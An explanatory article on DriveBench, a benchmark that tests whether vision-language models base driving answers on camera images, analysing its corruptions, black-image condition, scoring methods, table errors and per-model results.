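# DriveBench: how multimodal models answer driving questions when camera frames are corrupted or missing

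## Driving question answering and the use of damaged or missing images as a test

DriveBench is a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models (VLMs) base their answers to driving questions on what a car's cameras show. VLMs are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. In DriveBench, they answer questions with clean camera images, with images that imitate fog, dirt or a failing sensor, and with entirely black images. Xie, Kong and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, posted in January 2025 and published in revised form later that year at ICCV, a computer vision conference. Many of the models they tested scored nearly as well with corrupted or missing images as with clean ones.

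DriveBench combines two older kinds of test. Corruption tests degrade an image and measure how much worse a model performs, and blind tests remove the image.

### Why developers want a driving model that answers questions

A conventional driving system outputs boxes around other road users and a path for the car as a series of points, while a VLM outputs sentences. In a VLM, an image encoder usually turns each picture into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a language model generates the answer from those vectors and the words of the question. The language model was trained on a very large body of text, including a good deal about roads and traffic, so it can produce a fluent and plausible answer even when the vectors carry no usable information. A person reading the answer may have no way to notice.

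In *DriveLM*, Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for using VLMs in cars despite this. One is that VLMs may handle rare situations better. They train on web data, which is much larger than driving datasets, so they may have seen an unusual object that no driving dataset contains. The team expected this benefit, but their evidence for it was narrower. A VLM they trained on one driving dataset predicted the car's path better than a driving-specific system when they tested both on a second dataset with a different camera layout.

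The other reason is that people can question a VLM and read its explanations. Sima and colleagues pointed to European Union rules that require driving systems to be explainable. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023), who built the driving question set *NuScenes-QA*, added that users could check a car's perception by asking about it. An explanation helps with this only if it is based on the scene. If a car reports that it slowed down for a cyclist, the passenger will assume that it detected one.

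### nuScenes and DriveLM

The images in DriveBench come from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) described in *nuScenes*. Their cars carried six cameras covering the full circle around the vehicle, along with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each and annotated two moments per second, which they called keyframes. Each keyframe consists of six simultaneous pictures and contains on average 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. Only 19.4% of the keyframes show real rain, and 11.6% show night.

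nuScenes itself has no questions of the kind a passenger might ask. Sima and colleagues added them to 4,871 keyframes, at an average of about 91 questions per keyframe. Their annotators picked out the objects that mattered to the ego vehicle, the car that carries the cameras, and then answered questions about them from templates that five driving experts had designed. A program generated some of the perception answers from the existing nuScenes labels. The questions follow the order in which a driver might think: perception covers what is there, prediction covers what it will do, and planning covers what the ego vehicle should do about it. The examples below, from DriveLM's templates, all concern an object with the same tag.

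| Stage | Question | Annotated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the moving status of the object? | Going ahead |
| Prediction | Would the object be in the moving direction of the ego vehicle? | Yes |
| Planning | What actions by the ego vehicle can lead to a collision with the object? | Accelerate and go straight |

Where the table has "the object", the dataset has a tag with an identifier, the name of the camera that shows the object, and the object's horizontal and vertical position in the image. In this example, the camera is the front one and the position is 920.0 and 509.2. With the tag, annotators don't have to write a description such as "the second white van". The tag also puts some information about the scene in the text of the question, which becomes important when the images are missing.

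Sima and colleagues linked the questions in a graph, so that a model can use its answer to a perception question as context for a prediction question, and that answer as context for a planning question. A fourth stage, behavior, asks the model to predict the ego vehicle's speed and steering from a few fixed categories. DriveBench uses questions from all four stages, with some resampling because "going straight" was by far the most common answer about the ego vehicle's movement.

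### Measuring the loss from a damaged image

The standard form of the corruption test comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of synthetic damage, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, to the validation pictures of ImageNet, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet is a large set of photographs used to train and test programs that name the object in a picture. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is for damage that a model was not trained on. The test measures average performance over damage that occurs in ordinary life, whereas work on adversarial attacks looks for the worst small change an opponent could make to a picture.

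Hendrycks and Dietterich measured the damage in two ways. Their corruption error adds up a model's error rates over the five severities and divides the sum by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network used as the baseline. Their relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures to isolate the deterioration. ResNet-50, a later network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but relative robustness had hardly changed between the two. ResNet-50 named more damaged pictures correctly mainly because it was already more accurate on clean ones.

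Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) brought the method to driving in *RoboBEV*, two years before the same lead authors released DriveBench. They tested detectors that merge images from the six nuScenes cameras into one view from above. Six of their eight corruptions alter the images: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and fewer colors. The other two imitate hardware faults by dropping images. Camera Crash removes the same cameras throughout a drive, while Frame Lost randomly removes cameras at every moment, each with the same probability.

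In a longer version of the study, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 33 models. They reported each model's resilience rate, which is its average score over three severity levels of a corruption divided by its score on clean images. DETR3D, their reference detector, kept 94.74% of its clean score in bright images, 67.68% under Camera Crash, 61.65% under Frame Lost and 45.29% in snow. One version of another detector, BEVerse, kept less than 13% in the dark. Every camera-only detector performed worse on the corrupted data. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that took up this approach, using 18 camera corruptions and drawing 140 teams.

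A model that ignored its images would get perfect scores on these measures of deterioration. Its answers would be the same with and without damage, so its relative corruption error would be zero and its resilience rate 100%. This hardly matters for ImageNet, where a model must choose among 1,000 kinds of object. If it ignores the picture, it will be wrong almost every time, and its score on undamaged images will be very low. But when the questions are asked in words, a model can often score well without a picture.

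Xie and colleagues found an example of this in their 2024 study when they tested BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras with lidar. It scored 0.7138 with both sensors intact and 0.6802 when they set every camera pixel to zero. When they instead left the cameras intact and cut the lidar down to a wedge in front of the car, the score fell to 0.3340. They concluded that the detector relied disproportionately on lidar. Its small loss with black camera images therefore did not show that it could cope with camera damage. A VLM in this setting has no lidar, but it may rely on the text of the question in a similar way.

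### Removing the image to see what the question reveals

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) defined the task of visual question answering in *VQA*. They were concerned that people might write questions that could be answered without the picture, so they told their question writers to ask only questions that required it. For the multiple-choice version, they also had other people answer without seeing the picture and used those guesses as plausible wrong options.

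The precautions were not enough. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%. The question writers could see the picture, and people seldom ask about objects that are not there. Across the whole dataset, a constant-answer baseline, which always gives the most common answer, scored only 27.38. A model that learned from the questions and answers alone scored 48.21, about four fifths of the 60.36 reached by the best model with access to the images.

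To address this, Goyal and colleagues found a second, similar image with a different answer for most questions. A model without the image must then get at least one of the two wrong. They explained that balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not be enough, because the wording of each question would still predict its answer. After training and testing on the new pairs, the blind model scored 43.01 and the best model 59.14. The pairing widened the gap from 12 points to 16, though the blind score remained high.

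Driving questions have the same weakness. Qian and colleagues generated about 460,000 question-answer pairs from the object labels in nuScenes and trained one model on the questions alone. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a camera model, their best model with camera and lidar, and a model given the true object labels instead of sensor data. All except the question-only model use the same answering module.

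| Question type | Question only | Camera | Camera and lidar | True object labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something exists | 79.6 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 97.4 |
| How many | 17.2 | 20.4 | 22.2 | 46.2 |
| What object | 42.0 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 88.2 |
| What status | 51.3 | 54.7 | 60.6 | 96.8 |
| Comparison | 66.9 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 91.0 |
| All | 53.4 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 84.3 |

Qian and colleagues read the 7 points between 53.4 and 60.4 as evidence that visual data play a critical role. The last column partly supports them, because a model that knows what is in the scene scores 31 points higher than the blind one, so the questions do depend on the scene. But the sensor models captured less than a quarter of that gain, and the camera-only model beat the blind one by just half a point on comparison questions. Without the blind model's score, readers could not tell how little of the camera model's 57.9%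 came from the cameras.

These blind models had trained on the dataset and could learn its patterns. Another version of the test withholds the image from an already trained VLM only when the question is asked, which is closer to what DriveBench does. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images with questions from existing benchmarks, including charts, documents and everyday scenes. Six openly available VLMs answered the original questions correctly 40–69% of the time with the image and 5–9% without it. Removing the image can therefore remove most of a model's score when the questions require it. The drop also depends on the question format, because a model choosing from a few options will be right fairly often by chance.

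### Reading a small loss

Suppose a VLM answers 60% of a set of driving questions correctly with clean images and 57% in heavy fog. The small drop could mean that the model is robust to fog, which would fit earlier work. Xie and colleagues noted in the DriveBench paper that models with very large and varied training data had resisted image damage well. Testing the model with black images helps check this explanation. If it scores 25%, the foggy images must have supplied most of what it needed. If it scores 56%, the fog result is almost no evidence of robustness, because even the clean images contributed little to its score.

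A model that scores well without images may ignore images even when it has them, or it may use them when it can and guess well when it can't. Two runs with the same accuracy can also get different questions right. The score may be too coarse to distinguish an answer that describes the scene from one that would fit most scenes.

That last possibility depends on the measure, and DriveBench uses several. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model chooses the annotated answer. With four options, random guessing gives 25% on average.

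ROUGE-L compares a free-text answer with a reference answer by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and comparing its length with the lengths of the two texts. "The car is turning left" therefore overlaps heavily with "the car is turning right", even though the directions are opposite. Agrawal and colleagues avoided measures of this kind in 2015, partly because those measures agreed poorly with human judgments of image captions.

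The judge score, which the DriveBench papers call the GPT score, is a number from 0 to 100 that a second language model gives to an answer by following written instructions. In DriveLM's original version, the judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but no image.

Xie and colleagues used these tools to examine what they saw as a common assumption among developers of driving VLMs. They asked, "Are existing VLMs capable of providing reliable explanations grounded on visual cues for driving?"

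## How DriveBench is built: questions, image conditions and scoring

Xie and colleagues put the same driving questions to 12 models under 17 image conditions. They took the questions from DriveLM, sampling 200 keyframes from its training set because that set is publicly available. Each keyframe has images from six cameras, so the benchmark uses 1,200 original images. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers and left out cases that they found confusing even for people, so the keyframes are not a random sample of DriveLM.

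### Four tasks and 1,261 questions

| Task | Questions | Format | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 400 | Half multiple-choice, half open-ended | How a particular object is moving; which objects in the scene are important |
| Prediction | 61 | Open-ended | Which objects the ego vehicle should notice first, second and third on the way to its next position, what state they are in, and what to do about each |
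| Planning | 600 | Open-ended | Which actions are safe; which could lead to a collision with a particular object; what to do in view of a particular object, why, and with what probability |
| Behavior | 200 | Multiple-choice | How the ego vehicle is steering and how fast it is going |

In the multiple-choice perception questions, the model chooses whether a tagged object is going ahead, turning left or turning right, so random guessing scores about 33%. The tags work as in DriveLM, except that they give the object's position as fractions of the image's width and height. For example, one question is about an object at (0.5443, 0.5639) in the back camera image, slightly to the right of and below the center.

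The open-ended perception question covers all the cameras. For one scene, the reference answer includes a black pickup truck behind the ego vehicle, a white truck to the front right, a yellow truck in front and a black SUV behind. A model needs images from more than one camera to produce this list, and the question contains no tags that would identify the objects.

Each behavior question has four options. Each option combines one of five kinds of steering, from left to right, with one of five speeds, from "not moving" to "very fast". A still picture contains little direct evidence of speed, and the models received no earlier frames in the main test, so they had to infer the speed from the surroundings.

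DriveBench appears to have 600 planning questions, three for each of its 200 keyframes. The tables in both the January version and the ICCV paper list 600, with a total of 1,261 questions of all types. However, in the ICCV supplement, Xie and colleagues write that every keyframe has four planning questions. That would make 800 planning questions and a total of 1,461, which matches the text of the January version. The ICCV text has the lower total, so the "four" is probably left over from an earlier count.

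The number of questions also varies widely by task. Planning makes up almost half of the questions, while many keyframes have no prediction question. There are only 61 prediction questions, so a 60-point change in one answer's score moves the prediction average by about one point.

### Fifteen ways to damage a picture

The 17 conditions are clean images, 15 corruptions and the text-only condition, in which every image is black. In the main test, the questions are worded the same way in every condition, so each model answers 1,261 questions 17 times, giving 21,437 answers in all. Xie and colleagues generated the corruptions with image-processing methods from earlier robustness benchmarks, including their own RoboBEV.

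| Group | Corruption | What the procedure does to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and lighting | Brightness | Makes the pixels brighter |
| | Dark | Makes the pixels darker and adds the kinds of noise that a sensor produces in low light |
| | Snow | Creates flakes from random noise, smears them as if they were falling, and blends them in |
| | Fog | Blends in a patchy layer of fractal noise |
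| | Rain | Adds blurred streaks |
| External disturbances | Water Splash | Lays transparent round droplets over the picture and then blurs it |
| | Lens Obstacle | Uses an ellipse of random shape and position to blur part of the picture |
| Sensor failures | Camera Crash | Replaces the pictures from particular cameras with black |
| | Frame Lost | Replaces randomly chosen pictures with black |
| | Saturate | Makes the colors stronger or weaker |
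| Motion blur | Motion Blur | Smears the picture along a line |
| | Zoom Blur | Smears the picture toward or away from a center |
| Transmission errors | Bit Error | Introduces random errors into the bits of the image data |
| | Color Quantization | Reduces the picture to a small number of colors |
| | H.265 Compression | Applies heavy video compression |

These procedures change only the image. The rain corruption draws streaks across it but doesn't make the road wet or other drivers slow down, as real rain would. A model therefore has fewer clues that it is raining than it would on an actual rainy day.

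Several of the published results are averages over all 15 corruptions. Only two of these, Camera Crash and Frame Lost, remove pictures entirely. The other 13 leave some form of picture for every camera, and a few, such as stronger colors, don't necessarily hide anything that matters to a driver. A model can therefore have a high average even if it does badly whenever a picture is missing. The group averages have a similar problem, since the sensor group combines a color change with the loss of whole cameras.

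Xie and colleagues also don't say what severity level they used for the corruptions, in either version of the paper or in the readme of their software toolkit. By their definitions, severity controls such things as the radius of the motion blur, the extent of the bit errors and the amount of compression. RoboBEV had three levels for each corruption. DriveBench's image count allows for only one version of each picture per corruption, so the benchmark can't show how a model's answers change as the fog gets thicker.

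### Black pictures: Camera Crash, Frame Lost and the text-only condition

In RoboBEV, the difference between Camera Crash and Frame Lost mattered because detectors could use a sequence of frames, and a lost image could return a moment later. DriveBench uses single moments, so both corruptions give the model the same kind of input, with some of the six images black and the rest intact.

The number of black images depends on the severity level. In RoboBEV, Xie and colleagues dropped two, four or five of the six cameras for the three levels of Camera Crash. For Frame Lost, they dropped each image with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. They don't state which of these settings, if any, they used in DriveBench.

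They also do not state whether the black camera is the one the question is about. This matters because, when a question needs only one camera, Xie and colleagues give the model only that camera's picture. After a camera failure, that picture is either untouched or completely black. If it is untouched, the model gets the same input as in the clean condition, even if other cameras have failed.

The score on such questions is then a mixture of two other scores. If p is the share of questions whose camera is black, the expected accuracy is

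accuracy with dropped frames = (1 − p) × accuracy with clean images + p × accuracy with black images.

If the questions were spread evenly over the cameras, p would be about one third at RoboBEV's mildest level. The other two thirds of the questions would be no harder than before, so a small drop in accuracy would be unsurprising even for a model that relied entirely on its images. At the highest level, p would be about five sixths, and the condition would be close to text-only.

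The published accuracies give a rough estimate of p for models that do much worse with black images. Qwen2-VL 72B, a large open model from Alibaba, answered 60.0% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with clean images, 23.5% with black ones and 29.5% under Frame Lost. The formula gives a p of 84%, very close to five sixths. The estimate is also 84% for Microsoft's Phi-3, but 77% for InternVL2, another open model, and 69% for Oryx. The formula doesn't work for LLaVA-NeXT, which did worse under Frame Lost than when all the images were black. For Camera Crash, the estimate is 58–59% for three of these models but 18% for InternVL2.

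With 200 questions per score, these estimates can easily be off by ten points. They suggest that Frame Lost hid the relevant picture most of the time, so it was probably set to RoboBEV's highest level. One published example fits that level poorly. Asked for the important objects in a scene under Frame Lost, GPT-4o named objects in four of the six pictures, and the caption on the DriveBench project page describes them as visible. If each picture had a 5/6 chance of being black, four or more would remain visible in fewer than 1% of keyframes. Xie and colleagues may have picked the example because so much was still visible, but it leaves the level uncertain.

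For questions about the whole scene, the model receives frames from all the cameras, so a dropped frame removes only one part of the surroundings. A good answer would describe the objects in the remaining frames without guessing what is in the missing directions. Camera Crash and Frame Lost therefore test two different abilities, depending on whether a question is about one tagged object or the whole scene.

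In the text-only condition, every picture is black. The name is slightly misleading, because the image encoder still turns the black pictures into vectors and the instructions still tell the model to use the images. The model's only information about the scene is what the question contains, such as an object's tag.

A black picture can itself affect a model's answers. Xie and colleagues tested DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on DriveLM, on DriveLM's original perception questions. It answered 95.56% correctly with clean images, 64.91% when they set all the pixels to zero, and 90.72% when they instead set the encoder's output to zero, so that the language model received no visual signal. Neither method gives the model any information about the scene, yet the scores differ by 26 points. DriveBench uses black pictures in its text-only condition, so a lower score there may partly reflect the effect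 of an unusual input rather than the loss of information from the clean image.

### What the headline figures count

On the project page and in both versions of the paper, Xie and colleagues describe DriveBench as having 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The frame count is 200 keyframes times six cameras times 16 image versions, one clean and 15 corrupted. It excludes the black images used in the text-only condition. Xie and colleagues compare this count with the 4,794 test frames of DriveLM and the 36,114 of NuScenes-QA, but the comparison makes DriveBench look larger than it is, because its frames are versions of only 1,200 different pictures.

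The second figure is the sum of the 1,261 base questions and 19,237 questions about corrupted images. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 create the latter by rewriting the originals, for example to ask about the important objects "in the snowy day". They changed the answers where necessary.

| Further questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Identify the corruption (multiple-choice) | 4,000 |
| Perception, with the corruption named | 5,475 |
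| Prediction, with the corruption named | 799 |
| Planning, with the corruption named | 5,999 |
| Describe the corrupted scene | 3,000 |
| Sum of the rows | 19,273 |
| Total as printed | 19,237 |

The rows add up to 36 more than the printed total, probably because someone swapped the last two digits. If the rows are correct, the whole benchmark has 20,534 pairs. The error doesn't affect the main results, because Xie and colleagues computed those from the 1,261 base questions alone. They use the additional questions mainly to test whether models detect image damage. For Camera Crash and Frame Lost, some of these questions are about how many cameras have failed.

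The question files are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. The project's account there, drive-bench, has one file with the base test. The dataset's listing also shows a separate file for fog, which drive-bench uploaded in a batch of 15, presumably one for each corruption. The license on the site allows commercial use, but Xie and colleagues announced a non-commercial license in the January version of the paper.

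### The models and their instructions

The 12 models fall into three groups. GPT-4o from OpenAI is the only commercial one. Nine are open general-purpose models:

- LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion and with 13 billion parameters, and its successor LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion
- Qwen2-VL with 7 billion and with 72 billion parameters
- Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, with 4.2 billion parameters each
- InternVL2, from the research group OpenGVLab, with 8 billion parameters
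- Oryx, from Tsinghua University and Tencent, with 7 billion parameters

The other two are driving specialists with 7 billion parameters each. Dolphins, from NVIDIA, was trained mainly on BDD, a different collection of driving videos. Xie and colleagues trained their own copy of DriveLM-Agent, the DriveLM project's model, by fine-tuning a general model on the DriveLM questions for four passes through the data. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier.

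The copy of DriveLM-Agent may have trained on the questions it was tested on. Its training data comes from DriveLM, and DriveBench's 200 keyframes come from DriveLM's training set. Xie and colleagues don't say whether they kept those keyframes out of the model's training data. If the model did train on the test questions, its scores would partly measure memory. It answered only 40% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with clean images, so it can't have remembered many of those answers. Memory is harder to judge on the open-ended questions, because a model can remember the form of an answer without its content.

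Every model received the same instructions unless Xie and colleagues state otherwise. The instructions describe the model as a driving assistant with up to six camera images and list the cameras in a fixed order. They define the coordinates, with (0, 0) at the top left and (1, 1) at the bottom right. The model should answer multiple-choice questions with the chosen option and yes-or-no questions with "Yes" or "No", and explain each answer. The last sentence tells it to use the images and coordinates to answer accurately.

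These instructions stay the same when the images are black. They don't mention that a camera may fail or give the model a way to answer that it can't see the object. They also direct the model's attention to the object's coordinates, which are still available in the text-only condition. A model that reasons from an object's position without a usable image is therefore partly following the instructions.

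Xie and colleagues set both temperature and top-p to 0.2. These settings control how randomly a language model picks each next piece of text. A low temperature favors the most likely pieces, and a top-p of 0.2 restricts the choice to the few most likely pieces that together make up 20% of the probability. With both settings this low, a model will usually give the same answer to the same input, so chance variation between runs should be small. They limited answers to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.

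### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is available only for the 400 multiple-choice questions, half about perception and half about behavior. Xie and colleagues scored the other 861 with ROUGE-L, the judge score and BLEU, which counts short runs of words that appear in both the answer and the reference.

DriveBench relies mostly on a judge score from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, which scores each answer by a written rubric for the task without looking at the pictures. It also scores the multiple-choice answers, which is why the prompts ask the models for explanations. A model can therefore get a different judge score for the same choice if it explains it differently.

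The perception score in the main results table is the average of a model's scores on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so a rise in one can hide a fall in the other. GPT-4o's 35.37, for example, averages 41.87 on the multiple-choice questions and 28.87 on the open-ended ones.

Xie and colleagues also had people answer the multiple-choice questions, to check that the corruptions make them harder. They used 15 of the 200 keyframes and showed people a single camera's image whenever the models received only one. They reduced the chance of the same keyframe appearing under several corruptions, because someone who had already seen the clean version could remember it. They did not test people in the text-only condition. With 15 keyframes, one more correct answer changes a human perception score by almost 7 points, so the human scores for single corruptions are imprecise.

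### One question under four conditions

Xie and colleagues illustrate their main finding with the question "What is the moving status of object at (480,520)?" and the options "Going Ahead", "Turn Left" and "Turn Right". They print the replies for the clean image and the black image. The procedure determines what the model receives in the other conditions.

With the clean picture, the model answers that the object appears to be a car in the center of its lane, and that it is going ahead because it is facing forward. Someone could check the picture to see whether the object is a car, whether it is in the center of its lane and whether it is facing forward.

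The fog condition keeps the question and instructions the same but blends a layer of noise over the picture. The car may be faint or invisible, depending on its distance and the density of the fog, which is unknown. The model can answer as before if the car's outline is still visible, and otherwise may be able to use the line of the road or the position of other vehicles. A correct answer can therefore come from the car itself, the rest of the picture or a guess, and the accuracy score is the same in all three cases.

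Frame Lost replaces camera pictures with black at random. In one example, the question places a car in the front camera's view, so the model receives only the front picture. If Frame Lost leaves that picture intact, the model gets the same input as in the clean condition. If the picture is black, the model is in the same position as in the text-only condition, even when the other five cameras work, because it doesn't receive their pictures and can't look for the car at the edge of a neighboring view.

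In the printed reply to the black image, the model starts from the coordinates. It places the point "near the center of the image", infers that the object is probably a vehicle on the road, and concludes that it is most likely going ahead. It chose the same option with the clean image, so if the annotated answer is "Going Ahead", both replies get full marks for accuracy.

The reply also gets the position wrong. The pictures are 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, so the point lies 30% of the way across and 58% of the way down, clearly left of center. The pixel values in the illustration are probably a simplification, because the instructions specify coordinates between 0 and 1 and the examples from the actual test use that format. Still, the reply shows how a model can turn a tag into an apparent observation about the scene. Words such as "likely" and "most probable" make clear that the reply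 is a guess, but the accuracy score doesn't reflect this hedging.

### What changed between January and the ICCV version

The main table of judge scores and the accuracies with clean and black images are the same in both versions of the paper. The versions differ in their additional experiments and some of their conclusions. In the January abstract, Xie and colleagues wrote that VLMs "display heightened sensitivity to input corruptions", which is hard to reconcile with scores that barely changed. In the ICCV abstract, they replaced that statement with one that the models have some awareness of corruption but acknowledge it only when asked directly.

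The ICCV supplement adds three experiments that check whether the main finding depends on the test setup. In the first, Xie and colleagues removed the coordinates from the multiple-choice perception questions and instead drew a red box around the object in the image. When the image is black, the box disappears too, so the model has no clue to the object's position. In the second, they added the previous two keyframes, because a car's direction is easier to tell from several images than from one. They ran both experiments only on Qwen2-VL 7B and tested the extra frames only with clean and black images.

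In its third experiment, DriveBench tested four models on BDD-OIA, a separate driving dataset in which a model predicts which actions are possible. It used one corruption from each of the five groups, plus the text-only condition.

The largest addition is Robust Agentic Utilization, a method that uses a VLM to help an ordinary object detector. The VLM identifies the corruption in the damaged image and selects a restoration program that Xie and colleagues have trained for that type of corruption. The detector then works on the restored image. Weather rarely changes from one frame to the next, so the VLM has to run only when conditions change.

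They tried this with InternVL2 as the VLM and six corruptions from RoboBEV. Across the six, DETR3D's average detection score rose from 30.76 to 34.12, and that of BEVFormer, another camera-based detector, rose from 30.64 to 35.44. These are gains of about 11% and 16%, although the paper's text swaps the two percentages. Much of the gain came from snow, where BEVFormer improved from 16.9 to 41.3. With reduced colors, BEVFormer's score fell from 36.4 to 29.7 because the restoration program could not recover the lost shades.

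This experiment measures how well a detector finds objects, and the VLM doesn't answer any driving questions in it. Xie and colleagues suggest that pictures could be restored the same way before a VLM answers questions about them, but they leave that for future work.

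## What happened to the scores when frames were ruined or removed

With corrupted images, most models in DriveBench scored within a few points of their clean result. With black images, six of the 12 models kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions, and the other six lost 17 to 37 points. Four models also lost more than 70% of their score on the prediction task, while GPT-4o did about as well on every task as it had with clean images.

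### Judge scores on the four tasks

The table shows the judge scores Xie and colleagues published for five contrasting models. Each corrupted score is an average over the 15 corruptions. The last column is the mean of all 12 models.

| Task | Images | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL 72B | InternVL2 | LLaVA-NeXT | DriveLM-Agent | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Clean | 35.37 | 30.13 | 32.36 | 24.15 | 16.85 | 24.3 |
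| | Corrupted | 35.25 | 26.92 | 32.68 | 19.62 | 16.00 | 23.6 |
| | Black | 36.48 | 17.70 | 33.60 | 13.86 | 8.75 | 23.0 |
| Prediction | Clean | 51.30 | 49.35 | 45.52 | 35.07 | 44.33 | 40.7 |
| | Corrupted | 49.94 | 43.49 | 37.93 | 35.89 | 39.71 | 37.8 |
| | Black | 49.05 | 5.57 | 48.89 | 28.36 | 4.70 | 24.4 |
| Planning | Clean | 75.75 | 61.30 | 53.27 | 45.27 | 68.71 | 51.9 |
| | Corrupted | 75.36 | 63.07 | 55.25 | 44.36 | 67.60 | 52.2 |
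| | Black | 73.21 | 53.35 | 34.56 | 27.58 | 65.24 | 47.4 |
| Behavior | Clean | 45.40 | 51.26 | 54.58 | 48.16 | 42.78 | 38.6 |
| | Corrupted | 44.33 | 49.78 | 40.78 | 39.44 | 40.37 | 37.0 |
| | Black | 50.03 | 39.46 | 20.14 | 11.92 | 27.83 | 29.6 |

Average scores with corrupted frames are very close to those with clean frames. The largest drop in a task average is 2.9 points, on prediction, and the planning average rises slightly. Individual models' scores are nearly as stable. Across twelve models and four tasks, 42 of the 48 corrupted scores are within five points of their clean counterparts. The largest drop for any model is InternVL2's 13.8 points on behavior.

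With black images, only 19 of the 48 scores stay within five points of their clean values, while 23 fall further and six rise further. The average model keeps 95% of its clean score on perception and 91% on planning, but 77% on behavior and 60% on prediction.

The planning average looks stable partly because large gains and losses cancel out. InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL 7B each lost more than 15 points without images, while Phi-3.5 rose from 31.91 to 46.30 and Dolphins from 52.91 to 60.98. Only four of the 12 models stayed within five points of their clean planning score.

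Perception scores were low even with clean images. On open-ended questions, the average model scored 16.0 out of 100 with clean images, which left little room to drop, and 16.7 with black ones. On multiple-choice questions, the average dropped from 32.6 to 28.2.

The contrasts were sharpest on prediction. Qwen2-VL 72B, Phi-3.5 and DriveLM-Agent all scored between 44 and 50 with clean images and below 6 with black ones, and Oryx fell from 48.13 to 12.77. GPT-4o lost only about two points, and Qwen2-VL 7B barely changed, from 37.89 to 37.77. The judge may also give a low score to a model that declines to answer, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model did something wrong.

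Losing some cameras hurt prediction scores much less than losing all of them. Under Frame Lost, Qwen2-VL 72B scored 34.75 and Oryx scored 44.59. These questions are about the whole scene, so a model can still use the remaining pictures.

Without images, GPT-4o kept about 96% of its clean-image score on both prediction and planning. Most other models' prediction and behavior scores were not close to their clean-image scores, although Xie and colleagues describe the scores without images as "closely aligned with those obtained with clean image inputs" across tasks and models.

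Averaging over corruptions also hides some large effects. Phi-3.5's prediction score was 45.13 with clean images, 52.16 in rain and 9.67 in the dark. LLaVA-NeXT's behavior score fell from 48.16 to 15.90 in snow, while brightness had almost no effect on it. GPT-4o got its best planning score, 84.08, under Camera Crash, when some of the images were black.

### Errors in the published tables

At least six cells in the main table do not match the supplement, where Xie and colleagues list the judge scores for each corruption separately.

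| Model | Task | Images | Main table | Supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | Perception | Black | 28.26 | 21.5 |
| Phi-3 | Behavior | Black | 28.22 | 40.91 |
| Phi-3.5 | Behavior | Clean | 37.89 | 36.75 |
| Phi-3.5 | Behavior | Corrupted | 49.13 | 37.89 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Behavior | Black | 54.48 | 46.93 |
| Dolphins | Behavior | Black | 11.92 | 7.11 |

The supplement's values are probably correct in most of these cases. Phi-3.5 can't have averaged 49.13 over the corruptions, because its highest behavior score under any of them was 39.53. Its true average, 37.89, is in the main table but in the column for clean images. Two other values look like copying errors, because Phi-3's 28.26 is also Phi-3.5's score in the same column, and Dolphins' 11.92 is also LLaVA-NeXT's.

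The corrections change the averages by less than a point, but they matter for individual models. Phi-3's behavior score now falls 4 points without images instead of 17, and Qwen2-VL 7B's falls 2 points instead of rising 5. With the supplement's values, 43 of the 48 corrupted-image scores and 22 of the 48 black-image scores are within five points of the clean ones.

### Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions

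The table gives the percentage of correct choices for all 12 models. Each figure is based on 200 questions. Random guessing would score about 33% on perception and 25% on behavior.

| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behavior, clean | Behavior, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
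| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Dolphins | 7.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 23.0 | 44.0 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Mean | 49.9 | 35.4 | 25.0 | 23.5 |

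On perception, the first six models changed by at most 2.5 points, which is small enough to be chance with 200 questions. The two LLaVA-1.5 models scored 50.0% in every condition, the same as always choosing "Going Ahead". Dolphins scored far below random guessing even with clean images, so it probably often failed to give a usable choice. Only GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL 7B and Phi-3.5 did better than a constant answer with clean images and kept their accuracy without them.

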